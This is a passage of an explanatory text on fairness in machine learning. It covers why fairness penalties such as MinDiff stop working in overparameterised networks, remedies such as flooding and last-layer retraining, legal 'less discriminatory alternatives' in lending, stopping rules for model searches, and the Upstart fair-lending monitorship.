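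An overparameterised network breaks the assumption, so changing the group weights may have no effect. A network that can fit all its training data perfectly can bring every group's training loss to zero at once. The Pareto front then shrinks to a single point, and every choice of positive weights gives the same set of solutions. These solutions can still differ on the fairness measure when applied to new people, but BADR has no rule for choosing among them.

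## When a perfect fit on the training data hides unfairness

A network that fits its training data perfectly makes no errors on any group in those data, so its training errors can't show whether it will treat the groups equally on new cases. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, showed that this can make a fairness penalty ineffective. MinDiff, a penalty included with Google's machine learning software TensorFlow, made small networks fairer on new images but had almost no effect on networks large enough to fit the training images perfectly.

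### The MinDiff penalty

MinDiff minimises L₁ + λL₂, where L₁ is the cross-entropy loss, L₂ is a penalty and λ is the penalty's weight. It aims to reduce the equality of opportunity gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of positive cases that the network misses. That share has no useful gradient, so L₂ instead measures how far apart the two groups' scores are among people whose true label is positive.

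The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy. Let s and s′ be the scores of two random true positives from one group, and t and t′ the scores of two from the other. The squared form of the measure is

E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(s, t)]

Here k is a similarity function that increases as two scores get closer. With a standard choice of k, the result is zero if the two groups' scores have the same distribution and positive otherwise.

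### Two image datasets with a rare group

Veldanda and colleagues used two datasets in which one group is rare. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created the first, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images divide as follows:

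| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the images. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps with most training examples but is irrelevant to the right answer. The background takes the place of a protected group, so the opportunity gap is the difference between the share of waterbirds that the network misses on land backgrounds and the share it misses on water backgrounds.

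On the other dataset, CelebA, the network's task is to recognise blond hair. About 15% of the people are blond, but only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. The gap is the difference between how often the network misses blond hair in men and in women.

For Waterbirds, Veldanda and colleagues used a fixed pretrained network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then a random matrix followed by ReLU to turn those numbers into m features. They trained only the weights on these features. They varied the width m from 10 to 10,000, and the training error reached zero at a width of 400. 400 features can fit 4,795 images because the model only has to classify each image correctly, not match an exact score. For CelebA, they trained a whole ResNet-18 and varied the number of channels in its first block from 1 to 64, scaling the other blocks in proportion. The training error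 reached zero at a width of 11.

Networks beyond this point are not necessarily less accurate on new data. Without MinDiff, the test error on CelebA rose from 4.74% at width 5 to 5.52% at width 13, then fell to 4.99% at width 64. Researchers call this pattern double descent. As networks grow, the test error falls, rises around the size where a perfect fit begins, and then falls again. This is one reason developers feel safe choosing very large networks. In their abstract, Veldanda and colleagues describe the overparameterised networks as more accurate before any fairness training, but on CelebA the network of width 5 had a slightly lower test error than the widest.

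### Why the penalty stops working

When Veldanda and colleagues trained an overparameterised network on CelebA with MinDiff, the main loss fell to almost zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 steps. By then, nearly every blond person in the training data, male or female, had a score close to 1. Each average in the formula for L₂ is then close to k(1, 1), and the sum is k(1, 1) + k(1, 1) − 2k(1, 1) = 0. Since L₂ cannot be negative, this is its minimum, and its gradient is also zero. The remaining steps therefore can't make the network fairer, however badly it classifies blond men in new photographs.

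Demographic parity behaves differently. Suppose a lender's model perfectly fits training data on 100 people from each group, then assesses 100 new applicants from each group.

| Data | Group | Would repay | Of these, refused | Approved but would not repay | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Training | B | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| New | A | 60 | 6 | 4 | 58 |
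| New | B | 30 | 12 | 2 | 20 |

On the training data, the opportunity gap is zero because the model refuses nobody who would repay. On the new data, it refuses 10% of the people who would repay in group A and 40% in group B, a gap of 30 points. The demographic parity gap is 30 points on the training data, because the groups repay at different rates, and 38 points on the new data.

Veldanda et al. (2023), the journal version of the study, still includes this exception in its abstract. A parity penalty therefore stays active when the model fits the training data perfectly, but it can reduce the training gap only by making the model fit the labels less well.

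### Narrow and wide networks on new images

The table gives CelebA test results averaged over ten runs. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the MinDiff columns use λ = 1.5, the strongest setting.

| Width | Error, no MinDiff | Gap, no MinDiff | Error, MinDiff | Gap, MinDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.74 | 48.8 | 5.47 | 37.1 |
| 9 | 5.31 | 44.8 | 5.52 | 42.4 |
| 13 | 5.52 | 42.8 | 5.67 | 43.1 |
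| 19 | 5.36 | 44.0 | 5.45 | 41.3 |
| 64 | 4.99 | 42.5 | 5.40 | 41.6 |

At width 5, MinDiff reduced the gap by about 12 points and raised the error by 0.7 points, but the network still missed far more blond men than blond women. From width 13 upwards, MinDiff changed the gap by less than three points, and the 95% confidence intervals with and without it overlapped. The error at width 64 still rose by 0.4 points, so the penalty influenced training before the perfect fit stopped it from having an effect, but it didn't make the network noticeably fairer.

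Veldanda and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds. MinDiff substantially reduced the gap in models narrower than 400, with a small loss of accuracy, but it changed neither the gap nor the error in wider models.

### Keeping the training loss above zero

If a training loss of zero switches the penalty off, preventing that loss should switch it back on. Veldanda and colleagues tried four ways to do this:

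- **Weight decay** penalises large weights.
- **Early stopping** ends training once the loss on a separate validation set stops falling.
- **Smaller batches** make the gradients noisier.
- **Flooding** replaces L₁ with |L₁ − b| + b for some chosen level b. Above b this changes nothing, but below b the gradient points the other way and pushes the loss back up.

With b = 0.1, the network gives the correct class a typical probability of e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. The two groups' scores can therefore still differ, and MinDiff can reduce the difference.

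To compare networks at a similar level of fairness, they gave each group its own decision threshold, chosen on validation data to minimise the error while keeping the gap to at most 10 points. The table gives the resulting test errors on CelebA in per cent, with λ = 1.5 wherever MinDiff is used.

| Training | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No MinDiff | 5.92 | 6.51 | 5.76 |
| MinDiff alone | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6.07 |
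| MinDiff, weight decay 0.001 | 5.82 | 6.53 | 5.08 |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.1 | 6.15 | 5.82 | 6.57 |
| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.37 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| MinDiff, flooding at 0.05 | 6.28 | 6.30 | 5.49 |
| MinDiff, flooding at 0.1 | 6.30 | 5.25 | 4.67 |

With the right regularisation, the widest network did best, at 4.67% compared with 5.82% for the best narrow one. It also did best at the two weaker settings of MinDiff. Extra parameters therefore helped again once the network no longer fitted the training data perfectly.

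The table has no run that uses early stopping or flooding without MinDiff, so it doesn't isolate the effect of regularisation. Results at different penalty strengths suggest that regularisation alone does not explain the gain. At width 64 with early stopping, raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the error from 5.45% to 4.70%. Without early stopping, the same change raised it slightly, from 5.88% to 6.07%.

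The fairer network had a higher training loss than the ordinary network of the same width, but it was more accurate on new images. The ordinary network had an error of 4.99% without any limit on the gap. However, it had no such regularisation, which can itself improve accuracy. In Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 experiments with a larger network, strong weight decay alone raised average test accuracy on CelebA from 94.8% to 95.8%. A well-regularised network trained only for accuracy might therefore have been more accurate than the fairer one.

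No single remedy worked everywhere. Flooding helped little on Waterbirds, where early stopping and weight decay worked best. Smaller batches helped only near the width at which the network begins to fit the training data perfectly. The results of early stopping also depended on the validation loss used. At width 64, stopping based on the main loss gave an error of 4.70%, while stopping based on the main loss plus the penalty gave 6.80%.

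Sagawa and colleagues had already found a similar effect with another fairness objective, which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| Data | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight decay | 21.3 | 84.6 |
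| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong weight decay | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With standard regularisation, every network classified at least 99.9% of the training images in each group correctly. Stronger regularisation made ordinary training worse for the rare group, because a network that can't fit every training image gets the lowest average loss by misclassifying the rarest cases. It helped only when combined with the worst-group objective. On CelebA, this combination lowered average test accuracy by two to three points compared with ordinary training under the same regularisation.

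Sagawa and colleagues report that worst-group training brought no improvement at a perfect fit, but their results support this only for CelebA. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group test accuracy by 17 points, even though the networks trained with and without it both fit all the training images. A second objective can apparently still affect which perfect fit training reaches, by acting before the training losses fall to nearly zero.

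### Why a larger network can do worse on a rare group

Giving the rare groups more weight in the loss also fails when the model fits the training data perfectly. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) weighted the examples so that every group counted equally, then varied the model's width. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a test error of 25.6% on its worst group. Networks that fitted the training data perfectly had a lower average error, but their worst-group error exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for a model with 90 random features and at least 42.4% for models that fitted the training data perfectly.

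Their explanation is that training favours the perfect fit that memorises the fewest examples. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training images show a bird on its usual background and 50 do not. A network that relies on the background has to memorise the 50 exceptions. If the bird's appearance gives the right answer for only 900 images, a network that relies on appearance has to memorise the other 100. Each memorised example makes the weights larger, and gradient descent tends towards small weights, so it favours the network that relies on the background. That network fits the 50 exceptions in training but gets similar new images wrong.

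Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model that can memorise examples through extra noise features. If the rare groups make up at most one example in 2,001 and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the useful one, a model with enough noise features has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. Without noise features, reweighting can keep worst-group error below a quarter. When a perfect fit is possible, reweighting makes no difference in this model, because training converges to the same solution with or without it.

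Removing data from the common groups works better. If we keep only 50 images of each kind in the example, the background solution still has to memorise 50 images, but the appearance solution has to memorise only 10. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A wide network then had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about twice that of the ordinary networks in the MinDiff study, so the improvement came with a large loss of average accuracy.

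This drop in performance is not surprising when the test data contain the same spurious correlation. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between relying less on a spurious feature and keeping the ordinary test loss low.

Larger models do not always harm small groups. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size in a simulation, the overparameterised models did best on the worst-performing group. *How Does Overparametrization Affect Performance on Minority Groups?* (Roy et al., 2025) studies regression on random features where the groups have the same kinds of input but different correct answers. It proves that, under ordinary training, overparameterisation either improves results for the minority or leaves them unchanged.

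### Fairness penalties on X-rays and faces

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested several penalties on 223,413 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, labelled for five conditions. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random image with the condition gets a higher score than a random image without it. The table gives the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

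| Penalty on differences in | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Average loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Both kinds of error | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Average score | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

All the networks look fair on the training data. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that a penalty can even make a network less fair on new data, as the two lowest rows suggest. But the test set has only 234 images. The validation set has about 45,000 and shows hardly any difference between the networks, so it is safer to conclude that the penalties had little effect. The penalty on average loss did reduce the test gap for one condition from 0.088 to 0.016, but it increased the differences between age groups.

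They also computed the penalties on held-out images. The test gaps were still between 0.054 and 0.091, larger than with no penalty. They suggest that the network overfitted the penalty on the held-out images, as it would with any training data. The penalties were also poor substitutes for the AUC gap, which rose slightly even on the held-out images.

In a face recognition experiment, researchers trained the network to separate women's faces from one another more strictly. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people from the training data, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on people the network had never seen. Testing on new photographs of the same people is therefore not enough to show that a system is fair if it has to recognise people it wasn't trained on.

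Later work confirms the problem on other data. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) compares several fairness methods on the COMPAS records and finds that all of them are less fair on test data than on training data, especially when training data are scarce. *Equal Improvability* (2022) reports an exception, a five-layer network trained on German credit data whose fairness carried over to the test set. The paper measures fairness by the difference between groups in how easily rejected applicants could qualify in future, and a perfect fit on the training data does not automatically reduce that difference to zero.

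*Correcting Overparameterization Effects in Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, proposes that developers deliberately overcompensate by requiring a small difference on the training data in favour of the group that the model would otherwise disadvantage, instead of requiring equality. The paper gives a way to estimate a range for this difference. The developer then searches that range for the point where both groups' training examples contribute equally, on average, to the model's predictions.

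### Retraining only the last layer

A network that performs badly on a rare group may still have learned the features it needs to classify that group correctly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on ordinary Waterbirds images and tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7% on these images and 73.8% on the original test images. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

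Their remedy is to keep all the other layers and replace the last one with a new layer trained on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The average weights each group by its share of the training data. The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and in CivilComments it is to judge whether an online comment is toxic.

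| Data | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The gains for the worst group are large, but average accuracy fell by about four or five points on three of the four datasets. Whether this counts as a loss depends on the data the model is used on. On data where the background no longer predicts the bird, the retrained network would be more accurate.

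In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer for CelebA on a balanced sample of the training images, which included blond men that the network had already fitted. Worst-group accuracy was 80.7%. It rose to 89.0% when they left the blond men out of the original training and used them only for the last layer. They explain that a network represents images it has fitted differently from new ones, so a last layer trained on fitted images transfers less well.

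Held-out data also need enough examples from the rare groups. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the group balance of the training and held-out sets separately. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They conclude that earlier methods that seemed to work without group labels had balanced the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that were difficult for the network.

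### Measuring fairness on data the network has not fitted

A developer therefore has to measure the second objective on examples that the network has not fitted. If they use those examples to retrain a layer or choose a penalty, they need another set for the final measurement. This can be difficult when a group is rare. A random fifth of the Waterbirds training images would include only about 11 waterbirds on land. If the network misclassifies 25% of such birds, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.25 × 0.75/11), or about 13 percentage points. The benchmark avoids this problem because Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each type of bird on each background in the validation and test sets, which is rarely possible with real data.

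Even CelebA's validation set of 19,867 photographs would contain only about 170 blond men if they were as common there as in the training set. If the network misses 45% of them, the standard error is nearly four percentage points, so a developer testing a single network could not reliably detect a change as small as the one-point reduction that MinDiff produced at width 64.

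## How much disparity can be removed at equal accuracy

On new data, some models are fairer than an ordinary model and just as accurate. How common these models are, and how much fairer, matters to companies as well as researchers, because lenders and employers have long been expected to consider them under US discrimination law. Lawyers call them less discriminatory alternatives, meaning policies that serve the same business need about as well with a smaller disparity between groups. In lending, the disparity is usually the difference in approval rates, called the demographic parity gap.

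### Fairer networks with the same test accuracy

Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021), in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, searched for such models on four datasets: Adult, a version of COMPAS with 7,220 people, a version of Heritage Health with 171,070 patients, and Bank, which covers 41,180 clients of a Portuguese bank and is used to predict who will open a term deposit. All their models were neural networks with three hidden layers of at most 64 units each, trained for ten passes through the data.

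The researchers first trained 96 ordinary networks with different sizes, learning rates and other settings, and kept the one with the highest accuracy on validation data. They then trained networks with adversarial debiasing, in which a second network learns to predict people's protected attributes from the classifier's output, and a fairness term raises the classifier's loss when those predictions are accurate. They tried ten strengths of the fairness term for each of the 96 settings, which gave 960 networks. Among the networks at least as accurate on the validation data as the ordinary network they had kept, they chose the one with the smallest parity gap between the most disadvantaged subgroup and everyone else.

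The table gives results on separate test data, in per cent and percentage points.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fairer | Groups compared | Gap, ordinary | Gap, fairer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 69.4 | White and non-white | 14.5 | 2.6 |
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 69.4 | Men and women | 23.4 | 14.3 |
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 69.4 | Black women and everyone else | 17.7 | 15.6 |
| Adult | 85.4 | 85.6 | Men and women | 18.4 | 14.9 |
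| Adult | 85.4 | 85.6 | White and non-white | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| Bank | 89.7 | 89.7 | Privileged and unprivileged jobs | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Heritage Health | 86.0 | 86.4 | Up to 65 and over 65 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Heritage Health | 86.0 | 86.4 | Men and women | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Accuracy did not fall on any dataset, but the reductions in disparity varied widely. The race gap on COMPAS almost disappeared, while the age gap on Heritage Health, the largest in the table, fell by less than a point. Islam and colleagues report that their full search improved every fairness measure, but the gender gap on Heritage Health stayed at 2.3 points.

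On Heritage Health, giving up half a point of accuracy allowed a much larger reduction in the age gap, of nearly nine points. The researchers kept the ordinary network's settings, varied only the strength of the fairness term, and found a network with an age gap of 30.8 points and an accuracy of 85.5%.

The accuracy gains in the table are too small to show that the fairer networks are more accurate. The COMPAS test set has about 1,444 people, so the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 1.2 percentage points. The search also included ten times as many fairer networks as ordinary ones, and a longer search for ordinary networks might have found a more accurate baseline.

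Islam and colleagues suggest two reasons why a network can be made fairer without losing accuracy. Networks can make the same number of mistakes on different people, and a fairness term can reduce overfitting. They tested the overfitting explanation on COMPAS by removing the usual regularisation and varying the number of hidden layers. As the networks grew, the ordinary ones became more accurate than the fairer ones on the training data, but the fairer ones were more accurate on the test data at every size. The fairer networks did better on new people because they fitted the training data less closely, so they were not alternative perfect fits.

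Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) also reported negligible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy in machine learning for public policy. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, cite that study and the one by Islam and colleagues as evidence that developers can sometimes reduce discrimination without losing accuracy.

### When a fairer classifier exists

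Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when a classifier with no parity gap can match an existing one. They measure a classifier's usefulness to the lender by

U = TPR − λ·FPR

The lender approves a share TPR of the people who would repay and a share FPR of those who would not. The weight λ is how much the lender cares about bad loans.

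In the earlier example, 80% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 would repay, with 100 people in each group. With λ = 1, a perfect classifier has U = 1 and a gap of 20 percentage points. The lender could close the gap by refusing 20 good borrowers in group 1. It would then approve 120 of the 140 good borrowers, so U would fall to 0.857. Approving 20 bad borrowers in group 2 instead, a third of all bad borrowers, would also close the gap but would lower U more, to 0.667.

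The general threshold is

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) · (r₁ − r₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad borrowers, and r₁ and r₂ are the groups' repayment rates, with r₁ the higher. If the existing classifier has a utility of at most U*, some classifier with no gap is at least as useful. In the example U* is 0.857. If the existing classifier is better than that, the gap can shrink but not disappear. At a utility of 0.929, for instance, the lender can refuse only ten good borrowers in group 1, which leaves a gap of ten points. (The paper's printed formula for this second case is wrong. If the existing classifier has the same gap as the perfect one, the formula gives a smallest possible gap of 1.)

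Few real models come near such a high utility, so Laufer and colleagues conclude that a company can rarely claim that no fairer classifier exists. But the classifiers in the theorem can use each person's true outcome, which a lender cannot know in advance. Laufer and colleagues warn that the theorem does not show that a usable model is available.

Suppose, for example, that the lender knows only whether each applicant has a good or a poor credit record. 90% of people with good records repay, and 30% of people with poor records do. In group 1, 80 of 100 people have good records, and in group 2, 50 of 100 do. Approving everyone with a good record gives a utility of 0.64 and a 30-point gap in approval rates. The theorem's threshold is 0.87, so a classifier with no gap and at least the same utility exists. But a lender who sees only credit records cannot build it, because refusing anyone with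 a good record or approving anyone with a poor one lowers the expected utility. As in the earlier argument about the single best function, a fairer model of equal accuracy is generally available only if the existing model is worse than the best one possible with the lender's information.

### Why a company cannot always find the best alternative

Even a lender who knows the repayment probability for every type of applicant may be unable to find the fairest classifier. Laufer and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a fairer classifier with at least the same utility exists, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, the task of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to an exact target. Choosing which types of applicant to approve is similar, because approving a type adds a fixed amount to each group's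 approval rate.

The difficulty comes from demanding an exact answer. An efficient method exists if the lender accepts a result within a small margin of the best, so a rule that counts only improvements above some minimum size would remove most of the computational objection. The method assumes that the lender knows the true probabilities. A lender who has only a sample of past borrowers must also deal with sampling error.

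### Why a court cannot rely on measured performance alone

A rejected applicant who sues may offer the court a competing model. Comparing it with the lender's model is hard because the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The court could measure accuracy on the data the lender used to develop its model, and disparity on the people who later applied.

Laufer and colleagues show that a useless rule can pass this test. The rule approves exactly those people in the development data who repaid, so its accuracy there is perfect, and it approves every later applicant, so its parity gap among them is zero. A large enough neural network could compute this rule, for the same reason that it can fit random labels. With a model that flexible, someone can almost always produce a version that looks better on data they have already seen.

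Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory alternative by its expected performance on future applicants. Developers usually estimate this with held-out data, but a court may have none, because whoever proposes the alternative could have used all the available data to build it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that courts judge whether good performance on new data is plausible, partly by comparing the complexity of the two models. A very complex network proposed to replace a simple regression would need closer examination. This is only a rule of thumb, since very large networks often predict well on new data.

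Two models that look identical during development may turn out to have different gaps among later applicants. Laufer and colleagues argue that courts should use the development data to judge whether the lender acted wrongly, because the lender had no other data at the time. When choosing a model for future use, it makes more sense to use all the data.

### What random retraining achieves

Laufer and colleagues also tested how much repeated training can reduce the gap on Adult and on the German credit data. They used logistic regression, decision trees and random forests, but no neural networks. They trained 10,000 versions of each model, either on random resamples of the training data or with new random seeds. They then repeatedly drew 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap on a validation set, and compared its test results with the average of the 100.

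| Data | Model | What varied | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 | −0.011 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Adult | Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 | +0.013 |
| Adult | Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 | +0.012 |
| German credit | Decision tree | Training sample | −0.2 | −0.001 |
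| German credit | Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.4 | −0.006 |
| German credit | Random forest | Random seed | +0.2 | −0.003 |
| German credit | Random forest | Training sample | −0.6 | +0.003 |

The gap fell reliably on Adult for every model, but only the random forests also became more useful, and their gap fell by a point or less. No change was statistically significant on German credit, which is a much smaller dataset and had a tiny initial gap.

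The version with the smallest gap on the validation set often didn't have the smallest gap on the test set. On Adult, the two matched in 30% to 73% of the searches. On German credit, they matched in 0.4% to 1.8%, about the 1% expected from picking one of the 100 versions at random. A company that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to penalise a company just because it considered and rejected such a model.

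### When to stop searching

A company can always train one more model, so critics ask how long a search has to continue. Hays and colleagues treat this as an optimal stopping problem. The company determines the cost c of training a model and the value b it places on reducing the disparity from 1 to 0. It should keep searching as long as the expected reduction from one more model is greater than γ = c/b. Every candidate must already be accurate enough for the business, so the search compares them only on disparity.

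The expected reduction is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The company knows neither number, so the method puts an upper limit on each. If the smallest gap so far is u, no model can improve on it by more than u. After t models, the limit on the chance of any improvement is

p_t = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

for t of at least 2, where δ is the permitted chance of error. The company stops when u · p_t falls below γ.

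Suppose the best gap is 0.10 and δ is 0.05. The limit on the expected reduction from one more model is 4.4 percentage points after 10 models, 0.74 after 100 and 0.10 after 1,000. If the company continues until this limit is below 0.1 points, it needs almost 1,000 models, assuming the best gap stays at 0.10. If it can also assume that models become rarer as the gap gets smaller, the average improvement is at most u/2 and about 450 models are enough.

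The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reduction in disparity from one more model is at most γ when the search stops. The limits hold at every step simultaneously, so the company can check them after each model without weakening the guarantee. This makes the limits looser. After 100 models, the average chance that the next one improves on the best so far is about 1%, whereas the limit on that chance is 7.4%.

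The guarantee also needs an assumption about luck, because the company measures each gap on a limited sample. The model with the smallest measured gap usually has a somewhat larger true gap. The assumption is that this difference does not shrink, on average, as the search finds smaller measured gaps. True improvements are then no larger, on average, than measured ones. (The inequality printed in the paper points the other way, but the theorem needs this direction.)

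Hays and colleagues tested the method on Adult, on employment records from Alabama and on mortgage applications from New York. The protected group was everyone not recorded as white. They used logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees), so these results don't cover neural networks either. For each combination of dataset and model type, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each sample.

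The highest and lowest gaps often differed by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. The stopping rule generally trained tens of models more than necessary, and it did worse for logistic regression and for the mortgage data. The extra models were cheap, since the researchers trained about four million models in total for an estimated $165 in computing.

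Real lenders may gain less from retraining because they often have hundreds of thousands of records or more. With that much data, models differ less by chance, and each takes longer to train. The guarantee also covers only the chosen training procedure. Even if another random seed is unlikely to help, adding a fairness term or changing the input variables might reduce the gap much further.

### The search for a fairer Upstart model

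Upstart's platform assesses consumer loan applicants for banks and investors. Its model uses applicants' education as well as ordinary credit data. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that using education data could disadvantage graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

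Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of four public reports, describes Upstart's system as an "AI/ML" model, a label that covers many types of model besides neural networks. The system predicts the chances that a borrower will default or repay early, and uses them to estimate the payments lenders will receive.

The monitor measured disparity by dividing one group's approval rate by another's, and considered the disparity large enough to matter if the ratio was below 0.90. The ratio of Black to white approval rates was below 0.90 in data from 2021 and early 2022. The monitor then searched for alternative models by removing different combinations of input variables and adjusting the training settings.

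Upstart measured accuracy with a confidential error score, where lower is better. Two of the alternatives, Model 2 and Model 4, had higher approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants but also higher error scores. The exact ratios are confidential, but Model 4 would have raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90. The table compares both with Upstart's existing model. The financial estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right.

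| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error score | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Annual rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Either alternative would have increased Upstart's direct revenue, because Upstart earns a fee for each accepted loan, but would have lowered its partners' expected profits. However, the assumption behind the profit figures puts the alternatives at a disadvantage. The monitor found that all three models predicted too many defaults, and nobody knows how many of the applicants Upstart refused would have repaid.

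### Whether a small loss of accuracy matters

The monitor, Relman Colfax, argued that Model 2 was probably accurate enough even though its average error was higher than the existing model's. Upstart had tested its model by dividing past loans into five parts, training on four and measuring the error on the fifth, and repeating this for each part. The error varied between parts, and the standard error of the average was 10 points. Relman Colfax therefore treated any model within 10 points of the existing one as comparable, which included Model 2 but not Model 4. It reasoned that Upstart had implicitly accepted any performance within that range by using a model with this much uncertainty.

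Two further tests supported the monitor's view. When the monitor ignored early repayment, Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who would default. The monitor also trained two simpler gradient boosted tree models on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model had an error 8.9 points higher than the other's on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, and it was more accurate on two of five parts of the later data. However, this was not a clean test on future data, because the monitor had used the whole dataset, including the later loans, to decide which variables to remove from the fairer model.

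Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, describes Upstart's reply, which is to test two models on the same parts of the data and look at the difference in error on each part. The two methods can disagree. Suppose the existing model has errors of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 on five parts, and an alternative is exactly 5 points worse on each. The averages are 100 and 105, and the standard error of the existing model's average is about 7. The 5-point difference is smaller than that standard error, so the models are comparable by the monitor's method. But the alternative is worse on every part, so it is clearly less accurate by Upstart's method.

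Upstart's paired comparison is the better test of whether one model is less accurate than another, because some parts of the data are harder for both models and pairing removes this shared variation. The monitor was asking whether a real difference is large enough to matter, but its 10-point range does not measure that well, because the range depends on the number of measurements. The range would shrink to about 5 points with 15 measurements instead of five, and almost to zero with enough measurements, but the effect of an error on the business would be the same.

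A limit based on business needs would be more stable. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders accept a fairer model if a standard accuracy measure falls by no more than 5%, and that others apply the limit they use to decide whether an ageing model needs replacing. In routine updates, Upstart usually adopted a new model only if the error fell by at least 1 point. By that standard, a difference of less than 1 point is too small to act on, but Model 2's difference of 4.8 points is large enough. Upstart also argued that it depends on accuracy more than an ordinary bank does, because its lenders and investors can take their money elsewhere.

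Upstart never formally rejected Model 2. It had updated its system before the monitor, Relman Colfax, finished the analysis, so the monitor recommended applying the same standard to future models instead. Upstart refused, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. The monitor warned that a lender that demands exactly equal performance will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, because developers have already optimised the existing model for the chosen accuracy measure. Upstart replied that its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

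Upstart accepted most of the other recommendations. It agreed to search for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio was below 0.90. For ratios below 0.80, it planned to use a more powerful search based on adversarial debiasing, the technique Islam and colleagues tested. It had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores before the monitorship began.

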